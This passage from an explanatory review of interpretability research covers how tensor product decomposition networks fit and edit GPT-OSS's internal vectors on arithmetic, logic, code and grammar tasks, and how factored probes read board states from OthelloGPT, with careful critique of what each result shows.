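On the simple sentences, a TPDN with only three roles (subject, verb and object) performed perfectly. It needs 176 word-role vectors, two for each noun and one for each verb, to represent 102,400 sentences. The two occurrences of *the* never change, so the constant *b* can account for them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues note that bidirectional roles would be equivalent here, because the subject is always second from the left and fourth from the right.

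An additive code is perhaps unsurprising in a Transformer, because attention gives each token a weighted sum of vectors computed from the tokens before it. If the weights depended only on those tokens' positions, the sum would already be a TPR, with the words as fillers and the sets of weights as roles. Real weights also depend on the words, and each layer applies nonlinear steps, so the pattern may not survive to the middle of the network. This explanation of the mechanism is only a guess.

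McCoy, Soulos and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which is that they reproduced the behaviour of the new unpacking model, not that of the language model. The fits show how the period's vector is organised, and a decoder trained for the purpose can use that organisation. Finding out whether the language model uses it too requires a test on the language model's own output, so they ran one on GPT-OSS.

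### Word order or grammar

For the complex sentences they compared bag-of-words, bidirectional and syntactic roles. A syntactic role is a word's path through a dependency parse, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on and labels each link. The subject of the main verb has a short path, while an adjective that describes the subject of a *when* clause has a longer one, from the adjective to its noun, then to the clause's verb, then to the main verb.

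Bidirectional roles gave a close fit in every model and did much better than syntactic roles. With syntactic roles, *runner* should contribute the same vector to *After the sailor hired the photographer, the runner avoided the magician* as to *The runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer*, since it is the subject of the main verb in both. With bidirectional roles its contribution may differ, because its position is different. The poor syntactic fits suggest that it does differ.

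The result surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found a good deal of syntax inside language models. Their test may have favoured word order, since the unpacking models had learned to write the sentence out from left to right and perhaps used only the part of the vector that helps with this. So the researchers trained new ones to write out a parse instead. One group produced a constituency parse, which groups words into nested phrases with labelled brackets. The other produced a dependency parse, listed word by word from the main verb downwards. For *The physicist said that the librarian recommended the important writer*, the dependency parse begins with *said*, then gives its subject and the rest of the tree.

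McCoy, Soulos and colleagues fed the same fitted vectors to these new decoders without refitting the TPDNs. Bidirectional roles still performed best for both kinds of parse. They conclude that the period's vector mainly encodes the sequence of words, and suggest that the decoder may have learned to parse the sentence itself.

That explanation is plausible for this grammar, which has six sentence patterns and assigns nearly every word to a single category. A decoder that has the words in order can work out the tree by rule, so the parsing test could provide little evidence against a purely linear code. Syntactic roles could still have done better on the test, but they did worse.

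The result does not necessarily mean that grammar is completely absent. A bidirectional role such as (4, 7) also fixes the length of the sentence, here twelve words, and when there are only a few patterns, length and position together reveal a lot about what a word is doing. Vectors at other tokens may also encode more syntax than the vector at the period. When the researchers later fitted all the tokens of GPT-OSS's input, roles based on grammar did slightly better than positional ones.

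### Fitted vectors that work better than real ones

On complex sentences, the TPDN's vectors did better than the network's own vectors, which had been the standard for a TPDN to match in every substitution test so far. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the unpacking model reproduced 71% of the test sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the fitted vectors with bidirectional roles, even though it had trained only on real vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues report gains in the other models as well, often large ones.

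The gap between 71% and 96% of whole sentences is smaller when measured in individual words. If errors fell independently on the words of a twelve-word sentence, these figures would correspond to about 97% and 99.7% of words, so the fitted vectors would have to correct roughly one word in 35.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues explain the gap by supposing that the real vectors follow a bidirectional TPR imperfectly. The unpacking model learns to rely on that structure, and the deviations cause it to make errors. The TPDN, trained on the same vectors, captures the structure without the deviations, so its output is easier to decode. They take this as support for limitivism, Smolensky's view that neural networks approximate symbol systems but don't match them exactly.

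A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose one entry of the vector is 1 when the subject is *spy* and −1 when it is *poet*, plus a disturbance that depends on the rest of the sentence and averages zero. A decoder trained on these vectors learns to answer *spy* whenever the entry is positive. If the disturbance is −1.2 in a sentence about a spy, the entry is −0.2 and the decoder answers *poet*. The TPDN can't reproduce the disturbance with a sum of word-role pairs. Trained to minimise squared error over thousands of sentences, it learns a contribution of about 1 for *spy* as subject, and the decoder gets every sentence right when given the TPDN's vectors.

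But this account leaves out an advantage of the TPDN. The TPDN builds a new vector from the words of the test sentence, each given with its correct role, and never receives the language model's own vector for that sentence. It therefore isn't removing noise from that vector. If the language model's vector had lost a word, the TPDN's vector would still include the word, because the experimenter supplied it.

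In a second version of the toy case, there is no disturbance, but the entry is 1 or −1 in only seven sentences out of ten. In the other three it is 0, and the decoder can only guess because the vector has no information about the subject. The least-squares contribution of *spy* is 0.7, which is still positive, so the decoder answers correctly for all ten fitted vectors, including the three whose originals had no information about the subject. Fitted vectors should score better than the originals in both versions of the example.

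The injectivity theorem rules out a strict form of the loss, since a vector that belongs to exactly one text must in some sense contain all its words. But the vectors of two texts may differ only very slightly, or in a way that the unpacking model, a six-layer decoder trained on 200,000 sentences, can't learn to use. The model may then fail to recover words that the vector contains.

Giving the TPDN the right answer can't fully explain the result. The syntactic TPDN also receives the exact words, with roles that should be enough to rebuild the sentence, and it does much worse. Supplying the words helps only if the fit puts them where the unpacking model can read them. Since the TPDN and the unpacking model were not trained together, they can have learned those places only from the real vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues must therefore be right at least that the real vectors have a bidirectional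 code on average.

The editing experiments support the same conclusion. They used constituent surgery to replace one noun in the period vectors of five-word lists and of sentences like *The spy helped the poet, and the baker called the tutor*. For both, the unpacking models produced the correct edited text almost as often as they reproduced unedited text. Because surgery starts from the real vector, the fitted pairs must correspond to something in it. However, these experiments used fixed sentence frames, with TPDNs and unpacking models trained specially for them, rather than the varied sentences on which the large gap appeared.

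The 96% does not establish how completely any one real vector encodes its sentence. The 71% is a better guide to that, though it is a lower limit that a stronger decoder might raise. The results on lists are also puzzling under both explanations. The unpacking models made errors on lists too, and the TPDN received the exact nouns, yet the fitted vectors did only about as well as the real ones.

### How to tell noise from loss

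For each test sentence, one could compute the fitted vectors of the true sentence and of many near misses, in which one noun has changed or two have traded places, and check which lies closest to the real vector. The TPDN still receives words, but the true sentence is treated like any other candidate. Zhang and McCoy ranked candidates in a similar way to check their copying and reversing networks. If the true sentence came first about 96% of the time, the real vectors would contain the words, spread over thousands of entries, and the disturbance would have caused the unpacking model to fail. If it came first only about 71% of the time, the additive code would be incomplete in the remaining vectors.

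Training the unpacking model on more sentences, or making it larger, would be another way to test this. If its score on real vectors rose from 71% towards 96%, that would mean the information had been readable all along. A plateau would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect limits of the unpacking model as well as of the vectors.

The most direct check would be to block the language model's attention to one word in a random share of sentences, so that no later token, including the period, receives any information about it. A TPDN could then be fitted to a mixture of the damaged and intact vectors. If it restored the blocked words, and the unpacking model scored far better on the fitted vectors than on the real ones, a gap like the one for GPT-OSS could arise even when words are missing from the real vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues ran no experiment of this kind, so their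 results are consistent both with vectors that encode every word with some noise and with vectors that leave some words out.

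## GPT-OSS on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

The fits to the period vectors covered only one token per sentence and did not show whether a language model itself uses the tensor product structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment on GPT-OSS-20b, whose parameters OpenAI published in 2025. They replaced the vectors of almost the whole input with fitted TPRs and had the model answer from the replacements.

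### Replacing the input at every layer

Each prompt contains an instruction, one or two solved examples and a new question. GPT-OSS processes text from left to right, so the opening text shared by every prompt for a task always produces the same vectors. The researchers kept these and replaced the vectors from the first varying token onward. They included the formatting markers after the question because their vectors can hold information about the question.

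1. Run the training prompts through GPT-OSS and record the vectors of the varying tokens at all 25 layers. (The count includes the vectors that the model starts from, before its 24 processing layers.)
2. Fit one TPDN for each layer, which has to cover every varying token at that layer.
3. For a new prompt, compute the fitted vectors for all the varying tokens at all the layers and put them in place of GPT-OSS's own.
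4. Let GPT-OSS write its answer, and check whether the answer is correct.

GPT-OSS still computes the vectors for the tokens of its answer, but these can draw on the question only through the fitted vectors.

The researchers trained 3,750 single-layer TPDNs to cover five role schemes, six tasks and five random starting points. Analysing GPT-OSS took a little over 3,000 hours on H100 and H200 graphics processors, or about four months on a single one. They say they studied only one model because the analysis took so much computing time, so nobody knows whether the other six would give similar results.

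The paper is a preprint from August 2026, and apparently no independent group had repeated the experiment by early October. The companion paper by Zhang and McCoy isn't independent, because the two papers share an author. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to rebuild some of the software, because the researchers have released only part of their code and are waiting for an employer's approval to release the rest.

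### Six tasks

The grammar examples in this table are shorter than most of the sentences in the experiment.

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 * 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Code execution | *change* puts Q at the front of a list, *alter* reverses a list, *y* is S, M, V and *x* is U, C. What is *change(y)*? | Q, S, M, V |
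| Passivization | The swimmer who the politician advised avoided the accountant. | The accountant was avoided by the swimmer who the politician advised. |
| Tense reinflection | The detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the tutor. | The detective who recommends the astronauts recognizes the tutor. |
| Question formation | The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician. | Would the professor who the painter will encourage visit the musician? |

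All six tasks depend on how the parts of the input are arranged. In the arithmetic task, GPT-OSS has to multiply before it adds. In the code task, the prompt defines two functions and two lists in varying order, and the answer depends on which of them appear in the last line. In the tense task, *recognizes* has to agree with *detective*, although *astronauts* is closer. To form the question, GPT-OSS has to move *would* to the front, although *will* comes earlier in the sentence.

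Each syllogism prompt lists four possible conclusions, and the model has to pick the first that follows. The word "first" is needed because the researchers assume that every group has members, so more than one conclusion can follow. For example, if no gamblers are polite agents, then some gamblers are not polite agents.

GPT-OSS answered more than 96% of the questions correctly on four of the tasks, 94% on passivization and 76% on syllogisms. The prompts end with the marker that opens the final answer, so the model had to answer without the written reasoning it normally produces first. This may have lowered its score on syllogisms.

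The researchers generated all the questions from templates or small grammars. They used only words that GPT-OSS treats as single tokens, and in the grammar tasks they never repeated a noun, verb or adjective within a sentence. These constraints make the fillers and roles easy to identify. Ordinary text would need a far larger set of roles, and the experiment does not show whether a TPDN would fit there.

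### A role for each pair of positions

The researchers tested whether a token's vector encodes only that token or also the ones before it. In the "self" version of a role scheme, the vector holds one role-filler pair, for the token itself. In the "all" version, it also holds a pair for every earlier token of the question, so the sum has more terms for later tokens.

The researchers combined these versions with two kinds of role. Bidirectional roles use only word order, while task-specific roles come from parsing rules they wrote by hand for each task. For example, one arithmetic role is "the second digit, negated, in an expression that so far contains only +", one syllogism role is "the quantifier in the third candidate conclusion", and one grammar role is "the adjective that modifies the object". The fifth scheme, bag-of-words, gives all the tokens so far the same role.

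In the "all" version, each task-specific role pairs the position of an earlier token with the position of the token whose vector contains it, as in "subject noun inside object adjective". This lets the same word contribute differently to different later words. In *The tall poet helped the spy*, *tall* describes *poet* and has little to do with *spy*. If *tall* had the single role "subject adjective", the TPDN would have to add the same contribution to both vectors.

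Paired roles also suit the way attention works, because both depend on two tokens. Attention compares a query, computed from the later token, with a key, computed from the earlier one, to determine how much the earlier token contributes to the later token's vector.

These are the contents of each vector for *The spy helped the poet* under the "all" version of both kinds of role. S stands for subject, O for object, Det for determiner (here *the*), N for noun and V for verb.

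| Vector of | Bidirectional (all) | Task-specific (all) |
|---|---|---|
| *The* | The (0, 0) | The (SDet–SDet) |
| *spy* | The (0, 1), spy (1, 0) | The (SDet–SN), spy (SN–SN) |
| *helped* | The (0, 2), spy (1, 1), helped (2, 0) | The (SDet–V), spy (SN–V), helped (V–V) |
| *the* | The (0, 3), spy (1, 2), helped (2, 1), the (3, 0) | The (SDet–ODet), spy (SN–ODet), helped (V–ODet), the (ODet–ODet) |
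| *poet* | The (0, 4), spy (1, 3), helped (2, 2), the (3, 1), poet (4, 0) | The (SDet–ON), spy (SN–ON), helped (V–ON), the (ODet–ON), poet (ON–ON) |

The "self" version keeps only the last pair in each cell, and records its task-specific role as a single position, such as SN. In symbols, the task-specific vector for the *j*-th token in the "all" version is

$$\hat{E}_j = M\,\mathrm{flatten}\Big(\sum_{i \le j} f_i \otimes r_{p(i)\text{–}p(j)}\Big) + b$$

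where *p*(*i*) is the position that the parsing rules give to token *i*.

The bidirectional roles are also pairs of positions. The first number counts the tokens before the filler, and the second counts the tokens between the filler and the current end of the input. In *The tall spy helped the poet*, the extra word *tall* changes the bidirectional role of *spy* inside *poet* from (1, 3) to (2, 3), but the task-specific role remains SN–ON.

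### How well the fits did

Task-specific roles in the "all" version had the highest substitution accuracy on all six tasks. With these fits in place, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal level, with the largest difference on arithmetic. Because the "all" version did better than the "self" version, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues conclude that a token's vector combines information about several tokens.

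The comparison between task-specific roles and word order is less clear. Bidirectional roles in the "all" version came close to the winner, especially on the grammar tasks. The winner also had more roles on five of the six tasks, and so more adjustable numbers:

| Task | Roles, task-specific (all) | Roles, bidirectional (all) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 3,771 | 1,329 | 2.8 |
| Arithmetic | 185 | 94 | 2.0 |
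| Question formation | 1,283 | 1,038 | 1.2 |
| Passivization and tense reinflection (each) | 1,130 | 993 | 1.1 |
| Syllogisms | 1,772 | 1,956 | 0.9 |

The number of roles can't fully explain the differences in performance between schemes. On syllogisms, the task-specific scheme did better with fewer roles, and on code, its "self" version slightly outperformed bidirectional (all) with 99 roles against 1,329. Arithmetic is harder to judge because the task-specific scheme has almost twice as many roles there, but it also has an obvious advantage. GPT-OSS treats a minus sign as a separate token, so the last number is the sixth token in 7 + −6 * 3 and the fifth in 7 + 6 * 3, which makes counting tokens a poor way to find it.

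The fits are more constrained than those for the lists of nouns, where the TPDN could have learned an unrelated vector for every noun in every position. Here the role vectors have only 50 entries, far fewer than the number of roles in the "all" schemes, so they can't all be linearly independent. The researchers also held out some pairs during training to test the fits on new combinations.

Substitution accuracy counts correct answers, so a match in accuracy doesn't mean GPT-OSS gave the same answers as before. This matters most for syllogisms, where two runs that are each right 76% of the time could both be right on as few as 52% of the questions. The researchers could settle this by counting how often GPT-OSS repeated its original mistakes with the fitted vectors substituted in.

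As with the periods, the TPDN has an advantage over GPT-OSS because the parsing rules give it the correct roles. If GPT-OSS mistook a sentence's object for its subject, the fitted vectors would correct the mistake. But this time the fitted vectors didn't do much better than GPT-OSS's own, even on syllogisms, where there was most room for improvement. GPT-OSS's errors on syllogisms therefore probably arise when it works out what follows from the premises, rather than when it encodes them.

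The arithmetic result suggests that GPT-OSS does most of the multiplication while writing its answer. In 7 + −6 * 3, the fitted vector for the token 3 includes a contribution from the 6 and another from the 3. The 6 would make the same contribution if a 5 followed instead, so the vector can't contain a separate record of the product 18. If the model's own vectors do contain partial results by the end of the question, the TPDN loses them, which might be why the gap is largest on this task. The researchers didn't test this.

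### Editing fillers and roles

Constituent surgery, which Soulos and colleagues introduced with the SCAN network, doesn't depend on supplying the correct roles for the whole input, because it starts from the vectors that GPT-OSS computed. But it now involves many more vectors. Under the winning scheme, every token from *spy* onwards contains a trace of *spy*, and each trace has a different paired role. To turn *The spy helped the poet* into *The astronaut helped the poet*, the researchers have to change the vector for *poet* as follows:

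$$E'_{\text{poet}} = E_{\text{poet}} - M\,\mathrm{flatten}(f_{\text{spy}} \otimes r_{\text{SN–ON}}) + M\,\mathrm{flatten}(f_{\text{astronaut}} \otimes r_{\text{SN–ON}})$$

They make matching changes to the vectors for *spy*, *helped*, *the* and the period. In total, they change 125 vectors (five tokens at 25 layers), not counting those for the formatting markers at the end.

The TPDNs learned only to imitate GPT-OSS's vectors, whereas distributed alignment search, a related method, trains a model directly to make its edits succeed. A successful edit is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from a TPDN.

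McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 0.903. These are the examples that they describe in detail:

| Task | Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Change a number | 0.978 |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 0.978 |
| Code | Change an element of a list | 0.99 |
| Code | Change how often a function repeats a list | 1.00 |
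| Code | Change which function the last line calls | 0.95 |
| Code | Change which list the function receives | 0.96 |
| Code | Move a letter from one list to the other | 0.950 |
| Tense | Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Tense | Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | 0.892 |
| Tense | Move a relative clause in the same way | 0.958 |

An edit of the first kind might change the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 to an 8, so that GPT-OSS should answer −34 instead of −14. Changing the function that the last line calls has a larger effect, since GPT-OSS then has to apply a different one defined earlier in the prompt.

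Other edits keep the filler and change its role. For *The economists stopped the polite tourists*, the researchers subtract *polite* as an adjective of the object and add it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then responds as if the input were *The polite economists stopped the tourists*. Moving a relative clause requires editing many role-filler pairs, and one verb in the output must change from singular to plural.

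GPT-OSS uses position only to adjust the keys and queries in attention. Unlike the original Transformer, it does not add a vector for each position to its input. The positions that role edits change must therefore be ones that GPT-OSS learned to encode in its vectors, rather than labels that its designers built in.

The average of 0.903 is lower than most of the rates in the table. If each row is one of the 31 types, the other 21 average about 0.87. The researchers see the shortfall as evidence that GPT-OSS only approximates a symbol system, but it may also reflect the model's mistakes on unedited questions, especially syllogisms, and imperfections in the fitted vectors that the edits add and subtract. The average doesn't separate these causes.

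### Editing one token or all of them

The researchers then repeated the edits but changed only the vectors of the target token or tokens, leaving the traces in all other tokens unchanged. Edits to fillers still worked almost as well. For instance, when they changed *spy* to *astronaut* this way, the vectors for *helped* and *poet* still contained traces of *spy*, but these had little effect. Edits to roles worked much less well. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues infer that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at that word's own token but spreads information about structure over many tokens.

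The winning role scheme puts every earlier word into every later vector, but the model apparently makes little use of these copies to identify the words, and can instead read each word from its own token when it writes the answer. The copies seem to matter mostly because they record how the words relate to one another. If so, a smaller scheme that records a word's position but not the word itself might fit as well. The researchers didn't test one.

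### Sentence structure or word order

Bidirectional roles fitted the grammar tasks nearly as well as task-specific ones, so the edits that move an adjective might succeed simply by changing its place in the word order. To test this, the researchers built pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two places in the word order but between different grammatical positions. Take these two sentences:

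- *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.*
- *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.*

In both sentences, the edit moves *popular* from fifth word to eighth, where it modifies *librarian*. But in the first sentence *popular* moves from a phrase that modifies the subject to the object of the verb, and in the second it moves from the object to a phrase that modifies the object. The TPDN therefore supplies different vectors for the two edits.

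The researchers applied each edit to its own sentence and to the other one. The edits would be interchangeable if GPT-OSS tracked only word order, but each would work only on its own sentence if the model tracked only grammar. The table shows how often the edits succeeded, with the first number in each cell for sentences whose subject has a modifier and the second for those whose object has one.

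| Task | Modifier | Adjective moves | Edit on its own sentence | Edit on the other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passivization | Prepositional phrase | later | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Passivization | Prepositional phrase | earlier | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Passivization | Relative clause | later | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Passivization | Relative clause | earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.07 |
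| Tense | Prepositional phrase | later | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Tense | Prepositional phrase | earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Tense | Relative clause | later | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.38 |
| Tense | Relative clause | earlier | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.61 |

Edits almost always worked on the sentences they were made for. On the other sentence, 12 of the 16 success rates were 0.07 or lower, which rules out an explanation based only on word order. This is the best evidence that GPT-OSS's vectors encode grammatical positions, much clearer than the small difference between the fits.

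The other four rates lie between 0.38 and 0.61, and all come from sentences with relative clauses. A purely grammatical code would produce rates near zero there as well. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues conclude only that word order isn't the whole explanation, and elsewhere they consider it plausible that networks sometimes mix positional and syntactic roles. A mixture would explain both these four rates and why both kinds of role fit the grammar tasks so well.

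In contrast, word order fitted the period vectors much better than grammar did. Both findings can be true, because the experiments differed. The period experiment looked at one token after a plain statement, while here the researchers fitted all the tokens of a question, and the tasks required the model to identify subjects and objects. The grammatical roles also differed, since each word had only one in the period experiment. Repeating the swapped edits on plain sentences, without an instruction to transform them, would help show whether GPT-OSS encodes grammatical positions in the same way when no task requires them.

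## Reading tensor products out: the Othello network and the link to linear probes

Most of the experiments so far rebuild a network's vectors from fillers and roles. Researchers can also start from a vector and read the fillers out of it. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) did this with a network trained on the board game Othello in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Zhang and McCoy connected the two approaches by converting fitted TPDNs into probes and other standard tools.

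### Decoding and encoding

Neuroscientists call a model that predicts features of the input from neural activity a decoding model, and one that predicts the activity from the features an encoding model. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also applies these terms to artificial networks, and notes that "encoder" and "decoder" usually mean something else in machine learning. In this vocabulary, a TPDN is an encoding model, and a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, is a decoding model.

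The weights that read a piece of information can differ from the vector that the information contributes. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) illustrates this with two measuring points in a brain. Both pick up correlated noise, but only one responds to the stimulus. If the measurements are (*s* + *n*, *n*), where *s* is the signal and *n* the noise, the best reader subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But the signal contributes only along (1, 0), so treating the weights as the signal's contribution would wrongly suggest that the second entry carries signal.

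A successful linear probe shows that the information is present and that a weighted sum, which the network's next layer could also compute, can extract it. It doesn't show what else the vector contains or how its parts combine. An encoding model predicts the entire vector, so it can fail in more ways. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore hold that encoding models constrain theories more strongly, though they add that a single model's success means little until researchers compare it with other models.

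More powerful probes are harder to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a high-capacity probe may learn the task itself. For example, a probe trained on the vectors of a network that copies digits could learn to output the sum of the digits, although the network never needed to add them.

### Concepts as directions

Much work with linear probes assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In one common form, each concept has its own vector, and a network's activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. For example, in 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model, and when they strengthened that component, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge.

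To preserve word order, the hypothesis has to treat each combination of word and position as a separate concept, which Zhang and McCoy reject as unmanageable for natural language. The vector for *cats* as subject then need not resemble the vector for *cats* as object, whereas a TPR builds both from the same vector for *cats*. In both accounts, the network's vector is a sum with one term for each word in its position, and they differ only in whether those terms share parts.

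A board game needs far fewer combinations than a language. Othello has 64 squares, each of which is empty, black or white, so there are 192 combinations of square and state.

### What the Othello network encodes

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's pieces, which then change colour. The state of the board therefore depends on the whole game and has to be worked out from the list of moves, such as D3, E3.

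In 2022 Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, an eight-layer Transformer, on 20 million such lists. It learned to predict the legal next moves almost perfectly, although its training data didn't include the rules or mention a board. In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes could read the state of the board from the model's vectors. The probes had to label pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white.

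Lee and colleagues first repeated this. Their linear probe has three directions for each square, one per state, and each direction has 512 entries, the length of OthelloGPT's vectors. For each square, the probe predicts the state whose direction has the highest dot product with OthelloGPT's vector. The 192 directions have 98,304 parameters in total, and the probe classifies 99% of squares correctly.

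They then trained a probe in which the squares are roles and the three states, which they call colours, are fillers. Its parts are a vector *r* for each square, a vector *f* for each colour, and a linear map *P*, which turns the network's vector *E* into a binding matrix *B*:

$$B = P E, \qquad \text{score}(s, c) = r_s^\top B f_c$$

For each square *s*, the probe picks the colour *c* with the highest score. Suppose the colour vectors are (2, 0) for empty, (−1, 1) for the current player and (−1, −1) for the opponent, and that two squares have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let the binding matrix for some position be

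$$B = \begin{pmatrix} -0.9 & 1.1 \\ 2.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the first square, *r*ᵀ*B* is the first row, and its dot products with the three colour vectors are −1.8, 2.0 and −0.2, so the square belongs to the current player. The second row gives 4.2, −2.0 and −2.2, so that square is empty.

The invented colour vectors resemble the ones the probe learned. Their main axis separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the second axis separates the two players. Two entries per vector are enough because only the differences between the three scores matter. The probe did worse with a single entry, so it wasn't reading the board from the square vectors alone.

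With square vectors of length 52 and colour vectors of length 2, the probe has 56,582 parameters and matched the linear probe's 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues also tried a three-way version, which gives each row and column of the board its own vector and binds row, column and colour together. With row and column vectors of length 8, this version has 65,670 parameters.

### Recovering the linear probes

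For a fixed square and colour, the score of the factored probe is still a weighted sum of the entries of *E*. Multiplying out the product moves all the fixed parts to one side:

$$r_s^\top (P E) f_c = w_{s,c} \cdot E, \qquad w_{s,c} = P^\top \mathrm{flatten}(r_s \otimes f_c)$$

The factored probe therefore consists of 192 linear directions built from shared parts. Lee and colleagues compared these directions with those that the ordinary linear probes had learned separately. They first subtracted each square's average direction from its three directions, since shifting all three by the same vector doesn't change the probe's answer. The match was nearly perfect with square vectors of length 64 and still close with length 56.

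When the square vectors have length 64, the match gives no information about OthelloGPT, because each square can have its own one-hot vector, which selects one row of *B*, and *P* can store an unrelated pair of directions for each square. Lee and colleagues state that the factored probe is only a reparameterisation of the linear one in this case.

The three-way probe with lengths 8, 8 and 2 is also full-dimensional because, as they explain in their appendix, 8 × 8 × 2 gives the 128 numbers needed for two directions per square. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that OthelloGPT represents rows and columns separately.

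The parameter counts also look different in this light. A linear probe with 98,304 numbers has a redundant third direction for every square, and two directions per square need only 65,536:

| Probe | Numbers extracted from *E* | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, three directions per square | 192 | 98,304 |
| Linear, two directions per square | 128 | 65,536 |
| Three-way (rows, columns, colours) | 128 | 65,670 |
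| Factored, square vectors of length 52 | 104 | 56,582 |

Lee and colleagues compare the last row with the first, which gives a saving of about 42%. The saving is 14% compared with the second row, which they didn't train.

### What the compressed probe adds

When the square vectors have fewer than 64 dimensions, they cannot all be linearly independent, so the probe has to share something among the squares. Lee and colleagues asked whether the probe still works only because the linear directions nearly lie in a smaller space. They used singular value decomposition to approximate the matrix of 192 linear directions at lower ranks. At rank 80, which takes about as many numbers as the factored probe, accuracy fell to 85%. It reached 99% only at rank 120, which takes 50% more numbers. They conclude that the factored probe found structure beyond low rank.

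This comparison favours the factored probe, which was trained to classify under its constraint, while the low-rank approximation was made by compressing a trained probe without optimizing for accuracy. A low-rank probe trained from the start would make a fairer comparison. The factored probe also extracts 104 numbers from *E*, a count between the two ranks.

A control in the same paper weakens the accuracy result further. Lee and colleagues drew a random vector for each of the 192 combinations of square and colour, and represented a board as the sum of its 64 vectors. The vectors have no parts in common, so they follow the atomic account exactly, but a TPR probe trained on them also reached 99%. We therefore can't tell a factored code from an atomic one by high accuracy, even when the probe itself is built from shared parts.

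The square vectors themselves give better evidence. For each square, the researchers found the squares with the most similar vectors. In OthelloGPT, about 60% of these were neighbours on the board, and most of the rest lay on the same row, column or diagonal. The control with random vectors had many more unrelated squares. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for that control and 3% for a second control in which each square's colour was random. The network's vectors therefore reflect the layout of the board beyond what the statistics of the game and the design of the probe produce.

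But the probe's factorisation isn't unique, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing every *r* by *Ar* and *B* by (*A*ᵀ)⁻¹*B* leaves all the scores unchanged but can change which squares have similar vectors. The comparison with the controls is informative only if training tends to produce similar factorisations in all three cases, which is plausible because they share a procedure. Even then, similar vectors for neighbouring squares don't show that OthelloGPT uses the same colour vectors for every square.

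### Editing the board

To check whether OthelloGPT uses the information, Lee and colleagues changed it. They picked an occupied square, switched its piece to the other player or removed it, and asked whether the predicted moves became the legal moves of the altered board. The factored edit replaces one product in the binding matrix, and a pseudoinverse of *P* (the nearest thing to an inverse for a map that has none) translates the change back into OthelloGPT's vector:

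$$\Delta B = r_s \otimes (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})$$

They made the edit at every layer for the latest move. On 1,000 test cases, the average number of wrongly included or missing moves fell to almost zero, even when they edited several squares at once.

Adding the ordinary linear probe's direction for the new colour worked equally well, so the edits confirm that the board state affects the predictions but are not evidence for the factored form. They were also an easier test to pass than constituent surgery, because the researchers tried ten strengths for each edit on every test case, whereas surgery subtracts and adds fitted vectors at full size.

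Lee and colleagues suggest that directions found by linear probes may be projections of something more structured. Their example is a small Transformer trained on multiplication, in which each digit can be read along a linear direction, but the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, arranged by parity and by remainder modulo 5. Lee and colleagues don't claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or natively represents the board as a TPR. The paper also doesn't include the matching encoding test for Othello, which would rebuild OthelloGPT's vectors from squares and colours and run the rest of the network on the result.

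### A more powerful reader

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) decoded into a format further from the network's own. They represented each concept by a random list of 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1, and bound two concepts by multiplying matching entries. For *Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso*, the code is the product for Denmark and krone plus the product for Mexico and peso. They trained a nonlinear network with 55 to 71 million parameters to produce this code from a language model's vectors for the prompt without its last word. Multiplying the code by the list for Mexico should give something close to the list for peso.

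The probe found the missing word in 83% of cases on average across six models. It often succeeded even when the word wasn't among the language model's five most likely continuations. Bronzini and colleagues interpret these cases as knowledge that the model fails to express.

Another explanation is that the probe memorized the word pairs. Its training included the same pairs in a different sentence frame, so it could have learned that Mexico goes with peso and needed only to detect Mexico in the vector. The researchers showed that the probe fails on shuffled vectors, but that control doesn't test this possibility. And since they chose the binding operation, the probe's success isn't evidence of how the language model binds. They note that the main design, which maps only from the model to the code, can't support causal tests, although they try a two-way version in an appendix.

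### Deriving analogies from a fitted TPR

Zhang and McCoy started from encoding models instead. The TPDNs for their copying and reversing networks averaged 99.97% substitution accuracy, with an R² of 0.94. They also fitted TPDNs to vectors for 29,645 sentences such as *the linguist will see the student*, with 77 occupations and five verbs as fillers and subject, verb and object as roles. The vectors came from three embedding models, which are trained to turn a text into one vector for purposes such as search, and from three large language models, where they took the period's vector at the last layer.

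Their first derivation explains why analogies hold, by the same cancellation as in the equation for QMZ and VMZ. When the second number of 2 1 7 changes from 1 to 5, the other two products and the constant *b* drop out of the difference, which leaves the TPDN's linear map *M* applied to the one product that changed:

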